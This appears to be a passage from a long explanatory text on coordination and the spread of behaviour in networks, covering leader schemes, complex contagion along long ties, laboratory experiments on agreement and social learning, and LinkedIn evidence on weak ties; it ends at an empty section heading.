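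On a line, people can divide themselves into blocks of 2r + 1, with a leader in the middle of each. Each leader flips a coin and tells the block which action to take. One link in every 2r + 1 joins two blocks, and the people at its ends fail to match half the time. Inefficiency is therefore 1/(2r + 1). With r = 10, it is about 0.048, so 2.4 percent of neighbouring pairs don't match.

Nobody wants to disobey. Someone at the edge of a block knows that her neighbour inside it will follow the leader, but can't predict what her neighbour in the next block will do.

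No scheme does better than the leaders' scheme on a very long circle, which looks like a line to everyone on it. Two people 2r + 1 steps apart can have no source of messages in common, so they choose independently and differ half the time. When they differ, at least one link between them joins people who chose differently. So on average at least half a link in every 2r + 1 fails, and this minimum equals the inefficiency of the leaders' scheme.

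On a grid, the blocks can be squares with r + 1 people on each side, and inefficiency is 1/(r + 1). With r = 10 this is about 0.091, nearly twice as much as on the line.

#### Networks that can't be divided

Leaders work well if the network can be divided into small communities with few links between them, a property called amenability. This is impossible on an endless tree in which each person is linked to two people in the next level down. If the first ten levels form a community, 512 of its 1,023 members are on the bottom level, and each has two links to people outside the community. Large random networks have the same problem because small parts of them look like trees.

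Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that no other scheme works well on such networks. For any scheme, they measure how much each person's choice depends on the messages from those around her. Neighbours whose choices nearly always match must depend on nearly the same people. Each person can then pick a leader at random, favouring those with more influence on her choice, so that neighbours usually pick the same one. People who share a leader form communities with few links between them, so any network on which some scheme works well must be divisible.

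If the best division into blocks has an inefficiency of 0.4, the proof rules out only schemes with an inefficiency below 0.02, which leaves a wide gap.

Keeping messages private also matters, because if people could overhear the next block's leader, someone with more neighbours in that block than in her own would follow the wrong leader. Public messages can still work on networks that divide well, but the guarantee is weaker when some people have many neighbours.

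### Why the two games favour opposite shapes

When any common choice will do, two neighbouring blocks that choose differently lose only the matches across their border. People near the border still match their other neighbours, so the disagreement doesn't spread. The best network has few links across borders, and a line has as few as possible.

When the risky action succeeds only if every neighbour takes it, a person who might play safe discourages her neighbours, who then discourage theirs. Coordination is easier when each neighbour's unseen evidence is predictable, so that evidence should consist of many signals. The line does badly in this game because very little changes from one person to the next, which is also why it does well in the other game.

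The contrast also depends on what people send each other. Neither paper considers the following combination. Suppose people on a line are divided into blocks of 21 and play the risky game with p = 0.7 and q = 0.75. They send their signals privately to their block's leader, who tells the block to take the risky action if at least 12 of the 21 signals are high.

In the high state, a leader recommends the risky action about 93 percent of the time. Someone at the edge of a block who gets this recommendation is about 99 percent sure that the state is high. If it is, her neighbour in the next block has a 93 percent chance of getting the same recommendation. So she is about 92 percent confident that the risky action will succeed, and she takes it. The leaders have no reason to mislead anyone. With 12 high signals they are 93 percent sure of the high state, and with 11 they are only 70 percent sure.

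People on a line can coordinate if they see a simple recommendation instead of all the nearby signals. When everyone sees all the nearby signals, someone with good evidence can imagine a neighbour with slightly worse evidence, who can imagine another with worse evidence still. A simple recommendation hides these small differences.

### What this means for strong and weak links

Doubts of this kind hardly arise in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because news is conclusive and each person responds to what she sees her strong neighbours doing now. She never has to guess what they will do next. If τ is at most 1/d_max, she doesn't need them to follow her.

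If τ is higher, common knowledge could help, but people in the model have no way to use it. When Gus opened the better program by mistake at τ = 0.6, all his teammates saw how well it worked, and each could see that the others had seen it too. It was then practically common knowledge in the team that the new program was better. Under Chwe's assumption that people play the equilibrium with the most participation, they would all switch. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, they stay on the old program despite this knowledge, because the model assumes that each person takes the others' current choices as given.

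News from a weak link is different because it reaches only one person. If Ed shows Ann that the new program is better at τ = 0.6, she doesn't switch, so her teammates learn nothing. To get the team to switch, she would have to tell at least one of them, and each of the two would have to be sure the other would switch. This is easy with a teammate she talks to all day.

Less conclusive news could also change which strong component makes the best core for a star. With conclusive news, a ring of 900 people tolerates a much stronger wish to match than a clique does. But if people had only noisy signals and wanted to act only alongside their neighbours, those in a ring could have the same doubts as those in the line. In a clique, everyone would see the same signals, so each person could predict exactly what the others would conclude.

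## Computer simulations of spread along long ties

Most theorems about spread concern regular networks, such as circles, grids and cliques, or completely random ones. Real networks combine close-knit groups with some long ties, which connect people who have no neighbour in common. Researchers use simulations to study these mixed networks, and they have reached opposite conclusions about whether long ties help a behaviour spread.

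In these simulations, a person's choice depends only on how many of her neighbours have adopted the behaviour. There is no uncertain state to learn about, and with one exception every link works the same way. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a behaviour a simple contagion if one adopting neighbour is enough and a complex contagion if it takes two or more different neighbours. They give several reasons why people might wait for a second adopter. For example, a technology may be worth more when others use it, and a strange story is more credible when several people tell it. The model treats these two cases alike, although the first involves a matching payoff and the second involves information.

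### The width of a bridge

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev, Ed, Fay, Gus, Hal, Ivy and Jon stand in a circle in that order. Each is linked to the two nearest people on each side, and adopts a new program once two of those four have adopted it. Ann and Ben have the program at the start. Cara and Jon are linked to both of them, so they adopt in the first round. Dev and Ivy follow in the second, and everyone has adopted after four rounds.

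The program crosses three links to get from Ann's neighbours to Dev's. Ben and Cara are neighbours of both Ann and Dev, and their links to people further round the circle are Ben–Dev, Cara–Dev and Cara–Ed. Centola and Macy call such a set of links a bridge, and the number of links its width. All three links matter. Dev adopts because Ben and Cara have, and Ed adopts because Cara and Dev have.

If Ann's link to Ivy is replaced with a long tie to Fay, and Ben's link to Dev with one to Gus, Cara and Jon still adopt, but each of the other six people has only one adopting neighbour, so the spread stops. If both long ties lead to Fay instead, she adopts in the first round, and the program reaches everyone sooner than it did on the original circle.

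| Links | Rounds until all ten adopt, if one adopting neighbour is enough | Rounds if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| Original circle | 2 | 4 |
| Long ties Ann–Fay and Ben–Gus | 2 | Never (stops at four people) |
| Long ties Ann–Fay and Ben–Fay | 2 | 3 |

On a much larger circle, Fay alone could not convert the people around her. Starting the spread there would take a third long tie, to someone beside her. Three random ties almost never form such a bridge, but removing three links at random will almost certainly break the circle somewhere.

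When people have more neighbours, some links can become long ties without stopping the spread. If everyone on a circle has *z* neighbours, the widest bridges have *z*(*z* + 2)/8 links. A behaviour that people adopt only after *a* of their neighbours do needs a bridge of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links. With ten neighbours each, the widest bridges have 15 links, and a behaviour that requires two adopting neighbours needs only 3 of them.

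According to *Complex contagions* (2022), wide bridges usually consist of strong ties because strong ties cluster together. But a bridge's width depends on the pattern of links, not on how often people meet.

### Rewiring a grid

Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people on a square grid with diagonal links, so that everyone had eight neighbours. They replaced some of the links with random ones without changing how many links each person had. They started simple contagions with a single adopter and complex ones with one person and all her neighbours.

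When one adopting neighbour was enough, more random links always sped up the spread. When people needed two adopting neighbours, a few random links made no difference, a moderate number sped up the spread, and a larger number slowed it down again. The behaviour failed to spread at all once more than about 10 percent of links were random, or about 3 percent when people needed three adopting neighbours. The change was abrupt, with every run reaching either at least 99 percent of people or fewer than 1 percent.

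These results are more favourable to long ties than the article's title suggests, since moderate rewiring helped the behaviour spread. When everyone had 48 neighbours, some rewiring helped as long as adoption required no more than 16 adopting neighbours. At higher thresholds, long ties only slowed the spread.

### When one neighbour is sometimes enough

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel, Rahimian and Sen relax the strict threshold by letting people sometimes adopt below it. In each round, a person with two or more neighbours who have adopted is certain to adopt, and a person with exactly one such neighbour adopts with probability q. In the basic model, adoption is permanent.

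Suppose q is 5 percent in the ten-person circle where the spread stopped. Six people each have one adopting neighbour, so there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of them adopts in a given round. Whichever of them adopts first, everyone else adopts within three more rounds. The spread now reaches everyone in the rewired circle in about seven rounds on average, which is still slower than in the original circle.

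In large populations, the long ties win. Eckles and colleagues compare two networks of n people with an average of four links each:

- On the clustered circle, everyone is linked to the two nearest people on each side.
- On the rewired circle, everyone keeps the links to the people right beside her, and random links replace the others.

The clustered circle takes between n/4 and n/2 rounds, whatever q is. Eckles and colleagues prove that, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, the rewired circle takes fewer than

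4√n × (ln ln n)²/q

rounds. The rewired circle is therefore faster in large populations if q is well above 1/√n, which is 1 percent for 10,000 people and 0.1 percent for a million.

The proof follows the behaviour along the circle until the row of adopters is long enough to start new rows elsewhere. In a population of 10,000, a row of 100 adopters has about 200 random links, and on average about two people elsewhere are each reached by two of those links. These people are certain to adopt, and each starts a new row. At q = 5 percent, the first row takes about 1,000 rounds to reach 100 people, while the behaviour takes nearly 5,000 rounds to spread through the whole clustered circle.

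Behaviours with higher thresholds need more early adoption. If a behaviour has a threshold of θ adopting neighbours, the proof requires q to be well above 1/n^(1/θ). For a million people, this bound is 0.1 percent when θ is 2, 1 percent when it is 3 and 6 percent when it is 5.

#### How large the effect is

The proven limit is too loose to be much use for populations of ordinary size. At q = 5 percent, it falls below n/4 only when the population n exceeds about six million. For smaller populations, the evidence comes from simulations. With 1,000 people, spread was faster on the rewired circle than on the clustered circle once q was above 0.74 percent. When q was a few percent, spread took on the order of 100 rounds on the rewired circle, compared with nearly 500 on the clustered one.

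This advantage arises partly because a long tie can itself produce an early adoption somewhere new. The proof holds even if early adoption happens only between people who stand side by side. But in simulations with that restriction, rewiring helped only at much higher values of q, and the first few long ties slowed the spread.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real social networks from villages in China, Uganda and India and from American colleges. They set q at 5 percent and measured the time until 90 percent of people had adopted. Replacing 10 percent of the links with random ones shortened the average time in all five sets of networks. Adding random links shortened it more than adding links between people who already had a neighbour in common. In the Chinese villages, adding 10 percent more links at random shortened it more than adding 25 percent more between people with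 a common neighbour. The reductions were small in the college networks, where the average time was only about three to five rounds with or without the changes.

These tests are less decisive than they look because changing a tenth of the links leaves most close-knit groups intact. Centola and Macy also found that moderate rewiring can help spread. The circles are a harsher test because the rewiring there destroys every wide bridge.

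### The assumption that reverses the verdict

Early adoption alone does not make long ties helpful. Centola and Macy also tried a version in which people could adopt below their threshold, and long ties still slowed the spread and eventually stopped it. In that version, people reconsidered every round, so someone who had adopted early was likely to drop the behaviour before anyone joined her.

The conclusion therefore reverses only if people sometimes adopt early and then rarely drop the behaviour. Eckles and colleagues prove that their result still holds if adopters drop it with a small probability in each round. This probability must be well below 1/√n, and it must also be below q for the limit on the spreading time to be useful. In a population of 10,000, this means that far fewer than 1 percent of adopters can drop the behaviour per round. That may be realistic for buying a solar panel,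 but less so for a messaging service that people can leave at any time. In Montanari and Saberi's proof that long links slow convergence, people can also change back, and mistakes become arbitrarily rare.

The model also assumes that everyone with one adopting neighbour gets a new chance to adopt in every round, so sooner or later she will. Suppose instead that 5 percent of people always adopt after one neighbour has, and the other 95 percent never do. The average adoption rate in the first round would be the same, so it can't distinguish the two cases. But repeated chances would make no difference, and the spread along the rewired circle would soon stop.

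Strict thresholds look unrealistic. Eckles and colleagues point out that people often adopt after seeing only one adopter, even in studies that favour complex contagion, such as Centola's online experiment. They also cite a coupon experiment by Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025), in which a second friend's encouragement made adoption 2.3 to 2.9 times as likely. Under a strict threshold of two, nobody would have adopted after hearing from only one friend.

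Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, varied the chance of adopting after one contact and the extra effect of further contacts. Clustered networks outperformed random ones by 5 percent or more only where reinforcement was at least twice the baseline chance of adoption, and they consider effects that strong rare in field studies. *How Does Network Structure Impact Socially Reinforced Diffusion?* likewise finds that even a low chance of adoption after one contact favours random networks, and that the outcome depends critically on how long people stay engaged with a behaviour.

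### Communities that keep their own convention

*Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2010) simulates a coordination game in which people can always change back. Any two neighbours earn a if they both follow one convention, 1 − a if they both follow the other, and nothing if they differ. At each step, one randomly chosen person adopts the best response to her neighbours' current choices, or keeps her current convention if both conventions would earn her the same.

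They used four networks of about 1,000 people with an average of about six links each:

- a random network;
- a network with a few very well-connected people, called hubs;
- an artificial social network with clear communities;
- a real network of 1,024 researchers who had written papers together.

When the two conventions had equal payoffs and half the people started on each, the network with hubs often ended up almost entirely on one of them. In the two social networks, both conventions survived. Each community tended to settle on one convention by chance, and its few links to other communities were not enough to make it switch.

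A worse convention could also survive. With payoffs of 0.55 and 0.45, the better convention reached about 84 percent of the researchers and 83 percent of the artificial social network in typical runs. This fits Morris's result on cohesive groups, since at these payoffs a community can keep the worse convention if every member has at least 55 percent of their neighbours inside it.

When people made mistakes 2 percent of the time, communities had the opposite effect. The better convention took over, and it needed a smaller payoff advantage in the social networks than in the random network or the one with hubs. A few mistakes can convert a small community, as in the example of the 20 separate cliques, and the new convention can then spread from there. Clustering therefore helped even though people sometimes made mistakes, which is what one would expect if spread along long ties depends on adopters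 keeping the new convention.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of long ties, because the networks also differ in how unequally links are distributed, and only one of them is real. Each person reconsidered their choice only about 5,000 times, so the runs are far shorter than the waiting times in some of the theory. Tomassini and Pestelacci give this as one reason why their stag hunts did not always end with the risk-dominant action, the outcome that theorems about the very long run predict.

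### Links that differ in kind

The simulations treat all links alike, except for one test in which Centola and Macy gave random ties half the influence of local ones. It then took either one close friend or two acquaintances to persuade someone. As a result, too many long ties could stop even a behaviour that a single close friend can pass on.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, strong and weak links differ in what they carry, and news from a weak link is conclusive. While all of a person's strong neighbours are on the worse action, news from one weak link either always makes her switch or never does, depending on τ and her number of strong links, so no value of q strictly between 0 and 1 describes her response. Early adoption can still vary across a population if people have different numbers of strong links, but those who don't switch the first time won't switch the next time either, unless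 their neighbours switch.

The simulations also can't show whether people end up with the better action if the better action changes over time. Eckles and colleagues measure how fast a behaviour spreads, and long ties speed up the spread because adopters rarely go back. If the better program later became the worse one, that reluctance to go back would keep people on it.

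## Experiments with people on networks

The simulations fix in advance how many neighbours must adopt before a person does. In an experiment, people decide for themselves, while the researcher controls who is linked to whom, what the links show and what earns money. Researchers can therefore study information separately from payoffs for matching others' choices, though in most experiments all the links on a network have the same function.

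### When only unanimity pays

In two experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, people saw the current choices of the neighbours they were linked to, and earned money only if the whole network agreed. They had nothing to learn about the state of the world and, as in Chwe's theory, nobody gained from matching neighbours in particular.

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik (2010), in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus*, gave 36 students three minutes to agree on one of nine colours, for $2 each. The starting network was a chain of six cliques of six, with one link between each clique and the next. The researchers then replaced some or all of the links inside the cliques with random ones.

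The students agreed in 17 of 18 trials, and they were quicker when more of the links were random. When they tried to choose colours that differed from all their neighbours' colours on the same networks, random links slowed them down, so the best shape for a network depends on the task.

In the chain of cliques, everyone has at least five sevenths of their neighbours inside their own clique, which makes each clique very cohesive in Morris's sense. If people only wanted to match most of their neighbours, the chain should have stayed split once the cliques had settled on different colours. In the more clustered networks, the cliques quickly settled on their own colours, and most of the trial was then a standoff between them. But the members of a clique earn nothing by agreeing only with each other, so they had a reason to give up a colour that nearly all their neighbours were using.

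This also helps explain why long ties sped up agreement, although Montanari and Saberi prove that random links can slow convergence enormously. In their model, people who abandon their neighbours' action lose the payoff from matching it, whereas here they lost only time.

Judd and colleagues also measured each person's influence, partly by how soon neighbours adopted that person's colour. Influence was only weakly related to position in the network, and people who changed colour less often were more influential. By contrast, when people average opinions using fixed weights, influence depends only on who listens to whom.

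In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks*, Kearns, Judd and colleagues (2009) gave people conflicting preferences. Again 36 students had to agree, this time on one of two colours within a minute. One student might earn $1.25 if everyone chose blue and $0.75 if everyone chose red, while another might earn the reverse. The students agreed in 55 of 81 trials.

| Who preferred which colour | Trials that ended in agreement |
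|---|---|
| The 6, 9 or 14 best-connected people against everyone else | 24 of 27 |
| Two camps of 18, with most links between the camps | 14 of 18 |
| Two camps of 18, with links evenly divided or mostly inside the camps | 17 of 36 |

The well-connected minority's preference won in all 24 successful trials in the first row. The minority had the same kind of influence as the Royal Family, since many people were watching the same few. The other two rows fit Morris's account of cohesive groups, because agreement was harder when people mostly saw others who shared their preference.

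Strong preferences reduced agreement only when both sides had them. The two sides agreed in 14 of 27 trials when both stood to earn $1.50 for their own colour and $0.50 for the other. They agreed in 22 of 27 when one side had milder preferences ($1.25 and $0.75), and the side with strong preferences won 18 times. However, all 81 trials used the same 36 students in one session, so they are much weaker evidence than trials with 81 separate groups would be.

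### When matching neighbours pays

In *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2013), most of the 580 participants played a game in which staying out earned 50 points and joining earned 33.33 points for each neighbour who also joined. Joining therefore earned more than staying out only if at least two neighbours joined.

One of the networks was a triangle with an extra person attached to each of two corners. The extra people had only one neighbour each, so they could never gain by joining. A member of the triangle did better by joining if she thought each of the other two would join with probability at least 3/4. That is the threshold for stag in Skyrms's stag hunt, so staying out was the risk-dominant action.

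People played 40 rounds in groups of five, redrawn each round from a fixed pool of ten. When they knew the network, members of the triangle joined 74 percent of the time. In three of the four pools they kept joining until the end, and in the fourth they stopped. The theorems about rare mistakes predict the risk-dominant action in the very long run, but most people had not settled on it after 40 rounds.

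In another version, people knew only how many neighbours they had and that there was an 80 percent chance of being in the network with the triangle. The two alternative networks had no triangle. By the last ten rounds, only 4 percent of people with two neighbours and 15 percent of those with three were joining.

This looks like the problem with higher-order beliefs that Chwe describes, but the uncertainty also made joining less profitable. If everyone with more than one neighbour joins, a person with two neighbours who is certain the network is a triangle gains about 17 points by joining rather than staying out. If the chance of a triangle is 80 percent, she gains only about 8 on average.

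Charness and colleagues therefore tried a chance of 95 percent, which leaves an average gain of about 14. Joining still declined over time, and two of the four pools ended up staying out. The researchers conclude that even slight uncertainty can make coordination fail. Their statistical tests support this, but one of four pools also ended up staying out under full certainty, so the results differ by only one pool.

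They also tested whether triangles help people coordinate. In two five-person networks with the same number of links, people who could profit by joining together did so 71 percent of the time if the network had a triangle and 64 percent if it did not. In networks of 20 people, the number of links mattered much more than triangles did. With 20 links, people drifted towards staying out in two of three sessions. With 27 links, nearly everyone who had more than one neighbour joined, and arranging the extra links into triangles made no significant difference. These results only weakly support Chwe's argument that it helps when one's neighbours know each other.

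Zhang and Bolton (2012), in *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, found an even sharper effect of extra links. Their 160 participants each had two or three neighbours and knew little else about the network. Joining cost 100 or 130 points and brought 80 for each neighbour who joined. When half the people had three neighbours, over 90 percent joined in every round. When only a quarter did, about 50 to 70 percent joined. In both cases, it was an equilibrium for everyone to join or for nobody to join, so the theory allowed for this difference but did not predict it.

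The cost of joining made little difference overall, perhaps because at either cost a person gained from joining only if at least two neighbours also joined. In the sparser networks, people with three neighbours were much more likely to join than people with two.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more strong links make a person less willing to switch first. The experiments do not contradict this, because their payoffs are different. In the model, a person benefits from matching neighbours on either action, whereas in the experiments staying out earns a fixed amount, as hunting hare does in a stag hunt. An extra neighbour in the experiments can therefore only make joining more attractive.

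#### Circles and small groups

Ellison's theory predicts that people on a circle will reach the risk-dominant action quickly. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment by Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus that fits this prediction. People on a circle of eight, with two neighbours each, eventually settled on the risk-dominant action.

But people in closed groups of three, who also had two neighbours each, quickly settled on the payoff-dominant action. This is harder to explain with the theory, since a few mistakes should be enough to move such a small group to the risk-dominant action too. People in a small closed group may trust one another to keep choosing the payoff-dominant action, whereas players who respond only to the last round cannot.

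#### Inventing a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, studied coordination among equally good options. In each round, they paired every participant with one of her neighbours and showed both a picture of a face. Each typed a name for it. If the names matched, each earned $0.50; if not, each lost $0.25. They then saw each other's answers. Each link therefore let participants both earn money by matching and see a neighbour's choice. Participants didn't know how many people were playing and earned nothing extra if the whole population agreed.

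The researchers compared three ways of pairing 24 people:

- On a circle, where everyone had four nearby neighbours, pairs never matched more than 75 percent of the time on average.
- On a random network, where everyone also had four neighbours, the result was much the same.
- When anyone could meet anyone, the whole population was using one name by round 22 in every trial.

On the circle and the random network, only about a third of the population adopted the most popular name. Groups of 48 gave similar results, and a population of 96 in which anyone could meet anyone also reached full agreement.

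This seems to reverse Ellison's result, in which the circle converges quickly and the crowd takes practically forever. Centola and Baronchelli point out that the earlier theory concerns two options with different payoffs, whereas their participants could invent any number of equally good names. The difference in payoffs matters at the border between two groups on the circle, where a person has two neighbours in her own group and two in the next. If the next group's option pays more, she switches, and that option spreads as on Ellison's circle. But if the options are equally good, she has no reason to prefer either, and the border can last.

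The players in this experiment began with no shared name, so they also had an easier task than Ellison's players, who have to abandon an action that everyone already uses.

The random network did no better than the circle, although random links helped the students in Judd and colleagues' experiment agree. Those students earned nothing unless everyone agreed, so they had a reason to question a local consensus. Someone who already matches most of her partners on a name has no such reason, especially if she does not know that other groups exist.

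### Learning from neighbours' guesses

Other experiments pay people for being right, not for matching their neighbours. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020), each participant received a private signal about which of two states was true. Over several rounds, participants guessed the state, saw their neighbours' guesses, and guessed again.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated how many people reasoned like Bayesians and how many averaged what they saw, which with yes-or-no guesses means following the majority. Only 10 percent of 665 Indian villagers behaved like Bayesians, compared with 50 percent of 350 students at a Mexican university.

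Gale and Kariv prove that Bayesians on a suitably connected network end up choosing alike, but people who follow the majority may stay split. Suppose Ann's team all guess that the old program is better, Ed's team all guess the new one, and everyone follows the majority of the guesses she can see, including her own. Ann sees four guesses for the old program and one for the new, so she never changes her mind, and neither does Ed. The two teams stay split just as they would if they had strong matching payoffs, though nobody cares about matching.

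The teams would eventually agree if they averaged numbers instead. The theorems about averaging can therefore overestimate agreement among people who see only which option their neighbours favour.

The shares of 10 and 50 percent depend on the assumption that everyone is one type or the other. Agranov and Gillen argue, based on their own laboratory experiment, that neither model describes people well enough. They find that people pool information especially badly on networks with central hubs or weakly connected cliques. Even fully rational people would fail to learn with some combinations of network and signals, so a failure to learn does not prove that people reasoned badly.

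#### Joining a forum

The best-known experiment on clustering also had no payment for matching. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola placed 1,528 internet users in networks of anonymous "health buddies". When someone joined a new health forum, her buddies received a message about it. About 54 percent of people in clustered networks joined the forum, compared with 38 percent in random networks with the same number of links per person.

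This supports Centola and Macy's simulations, in which people wait for a second neighbour to adopt. It does not refute the later theorem that long ties speed up adoption if people sometimes adopt after hearing from one neighbour, because that theorem concerns large populations. The largest experimental network had 144 people. At that size, the theorem predicts faster spread with long ties only if the chance of such early adoption in each round is well above 1/√144, or about 8 percent.

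### Being right together

In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) combine private information with a need to agree. At the start of each round, a computer picks red or blue at random as the correct colour. It then gives 60 percent of the players a private signal for that colour and 40 percent a signal for the other. Players choose a colour, see their neighbours' choices in real time, and can change their own at any time.

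If all the players are on the correct colour at the same moment, the round ends and each earns $0.50. If this does not happen within 60 to 90 seconds, depending on group size, nobody earns anything. Links only let players see their neighbours' choices, while the payoff depends on the whole population, as in Molavi and colleagues' model.

The players were 415 pupils at a charter high school and 265 undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Each group played 16 rounds, and its members changed places on the network each round. Brocas and Carrillo varied how many neighbours players had and whether the wrong signals were spread evenly or concentrated in one or two small parts of the network.

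| Players | Success in all rounds | Many neighbours, wrong signals spread out | Few neighbours, wrong signals concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pupils | 26% | 36% | 13% |
| 15 pupils | 21% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 undergraduates | 82% | 88% | 63% |
| 15 undergraduates | 70% | 79% | 68% |
| 20 undergraduates | About 21% | 45% | 5% |

(The overall figure for groups of 20 follows from the undergraduates' average earnings.)

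Brocas and Carrillo conclude that agreement is harder in larger groups, with fewer neighbours, and when wrong signals are concentrated. But concentrated wrong signals significantly reduced success only among the undergraduates, and having fewer neighbours did so only among the pupils. Group size made a large difference only when undergraduates played in groups of 20.

#### How a group gets stuck

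The networks of 20 consisted of four clusters of five people. In the sparser version, everyone had three neighbours. If two adjacent clusters choose red and the other two choose blue, eight of the ten people on each side see only their own colour, and the other two see it on two of their three neighbours. Everyone therefore agrees with most of their neighbours, even though the group is evenly split.

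The players could also learn from the clock. If it was still running when a player's neighbours all agreed with her, either someone elsewhere disagreed or everyone was wrong. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that the undergraduates tended to suspect that their own neighbourhood was wrong, while the pupils tended to blame others.

The players' behaviour is consistent with this. In groups of ten, the undergraduates all chose the wrong colour at once and then moved away from it in 32 percent of rounds, and got stuck on it in only 1 percent. The pupils moved away in 18 percent of rounds and got stuck in 8 percent.

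The pupils also put less information into the network. In their first choices, undergraduates followed their signals 92 percent of the time, so about 58 percent of those choices were correct. Pupils followed theirs only 64 percent of the time, so about 53 percent were correct. Even someone who could see the whole network would have learned little from a majority that small.

Private signals had little effect on people's choices after that. At the end of a round, undergraduates had chosen the correct colour 88 percent of the time if their own signal had been right and 84 percent of the time if it had been wrong. Most of them clearly gave up their signals when their neighbours' choices contradicted them.

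Brocas and Carrillo doubt that a few stubborn players caused the failures, because on average only about half the players were correct when a failed round ended. But the average would also be about half if nearly all players were correct in some failed rounds and almost none were in others, so it does not rule out a few stubborn players as the cause.

#### What success measures

A group could win every round without using its signals if everyone chose red for the first half of the round and blue for the second. The players had no chance to agree on such a plan, but the fact that it would work shows that the task tests how well people coordinate at least as much as how well they pool information.

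It also makes the results hard to compare with Molavi's theorems on learning. The theorems apply to people who can choose any number, but these players could choose only between two colours. The players also had at most 90 seconds, and the theorems don't cover how long agreement takes.

People in the experiments sometimes switched colour without new information, which the leading model, by Acemoglu and colleagues, rules out. In the networks of 15, Brocas and Carrillo looked at what happened after all five members of a cluster had chosen the same colour. When an undergraduate then switched, about half the time she had seen no neighbour on the other colour. Among pupils, it was more than two thirds of the time.

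But players in this experiment lose nothing by making a tentative choice, whereas agents in the model lose matches with strong neighbours. If players were penalised for every second they weren't coordinated with their neighbours, they might well explore less.

#### Talking before choosing

Communication can help people coordinate. In *Communication, Coordination, and Networks*, Choi and Lee (2014) let people exchange messages along a network before they played a coordination game in which their preferences conflicted. The networks included a star, a line and a kite. People used the links to announce what they intended to do, and there was no uncertain state to learn about.

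Longer conversations made coordination more likely. When people coordinated, their messages had usually converged already. That fits Chwe's theory, although players with conflicting preferences have a reason to bluff, which his model leaves out.

Success and the division of the gains also varied a good deal between networks. In a star, the people at the edge learn each other's intentions only from the person in the centre, which could give her an advantage. Longer conversations made the outcomes more equal, much as Ann lost her extra influence in the later rounds of the budget example.

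### Strong and weak links in the laboratory

None of these experiments has two kinds of link, and no other published experiment seems to have varied strong and weak links separately. The nearest work, *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination* (Gächter, Starmer and colleagues, 2021), studies how close people are to each other and reports the mixed effects described in its title. Closeness is part of what Granovetter meant by a strong tie, but it is different from what a link carries.

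A direct test of the leading model could use two teams of four, like Ann's and Ed's. Teammates would see each other's earnings at once and earn τ for every match. A single link between the teams would open only occasionally and pay nothing for matching. After everyone had started on the worse program, one team would learn that the other program was better. The model predicts that the news will lead the second team to switch at τ = 0.3 but not at τ = 0.6.

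The second prediction is more doubtful. At τ = 0.6, a teammate who switched first would lose money only until one other person joined her, and people in the experiments often tried a colour that none of their neighbours was using. However, they could usually do so for free.

The starting point matters too. In Acemoglu and colleagues' result about lock-in, and in Ellison's and Morris's accounts of how a new action spreads, everyone starts with the same action. In the experiments on colours, names and joining, people had no established action to abandon at the start. The better action also stayed the same throughout each round, so these experiments cannot show whether weak links help people keep up when it changes.

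## Evidence from the field

Researchers in the field can often see only that linked people tend to act alike, which could have several explanations. They don't decide what people learn through each link or how it affects their payoffs, as they would in a laboratory.

Suppose Ben starts using the new program and his teammate Ann follows a month later. His results may have convinced her that it is better, or she may have switched so that they could keep exchanging files. Ben may also have had no influence on her, and both may have switched because an update made the old program worse for the kind of work they do. Telling these explanations apart is an identification problem. Information, matching payoffs and similarity all predict that people adopt soon after their neighbours do, so more observations of that pattern don't help distinguish between them.

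Random assignment can rule out similarity as the reason connected people behave alike. If a coin toss decides whether Ben gets training in the new program, his colleagues are on average like those of someone who lost the toss, so any later difference in what the colleagues do must come from the training. But the coin toss doesn't show whether Ann followed Ben for information or to match him. The kind of choice can help answer that. A farmer who copies how her neighbours plant maize is probably after information, because she gains little from matching them, whereas a protester gains a lot from company and so may well be joining to match others.

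### Job news on LinkedIn

Granovetter's figures on how people hear about jobs came from a few dozen workers. Experiments on LinkedIn have since provided a much larger test. Between 2015 and 2019, the company randomly gave members different versions of "People You May Know", a feature that suggests new contacts. Some versions led members to form more weak ties than others. The experiments covered more than 20 million people, who formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs.

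Researchers measured the strength of a tie by how often the two members messaged each other and, separately, by the share of their contacts that they had in common. In the original office of eight, three other people know Ann or Ben, and two of them (Cara and Dev) know both, so the tie between Ann and Ben has a strength of 2/3 by the second measure. The tie between Ann and Ed has a strength of 0 by the same measure.

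The researchers counted a tie as leading to a job if one member joined a company where the other had worked for at least a year, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. In a simple comparison, strong ties led to more jobs. But people with many contacts in common often have similar careers, and might have joined the same company anyway. The researchers therefore used only the differences in ties that the random assignment had caused. If one version of the feature gives people more weak ties than another, the number of extra job changes per extra tie measures the effect of a weak tie on job changes.

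This reversed the result for messaging, as ties with the least messaging led to the most job moves and ties with the most messaging led to the fewest. The chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of mutual contacts up to about ten, then fell. Someone with no mutual contacts may work in an unrelated field, while someone with many probably hears of the same vacancies.

These experiments estimate the effect of one more tie of each kind, so they avoid Light's objection to Granovetter's figures. However, a strong tie here is a new online contact with many mutual contacts, which is not the same as a close friend. Members also chose how much to message each other, and two people can work for the same company without either having told the other about a job.

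The experiments test whether weak ties carry useful information, in a setting where people gain little from making the same choice as their contacts. A new job, for example, doesn't normally pay more because a contact works at the same company. The results therefore can't show whether people would act on an acquaintance's news if that meant giving up something they share with their close contacts.

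### When one informed contact is not enough

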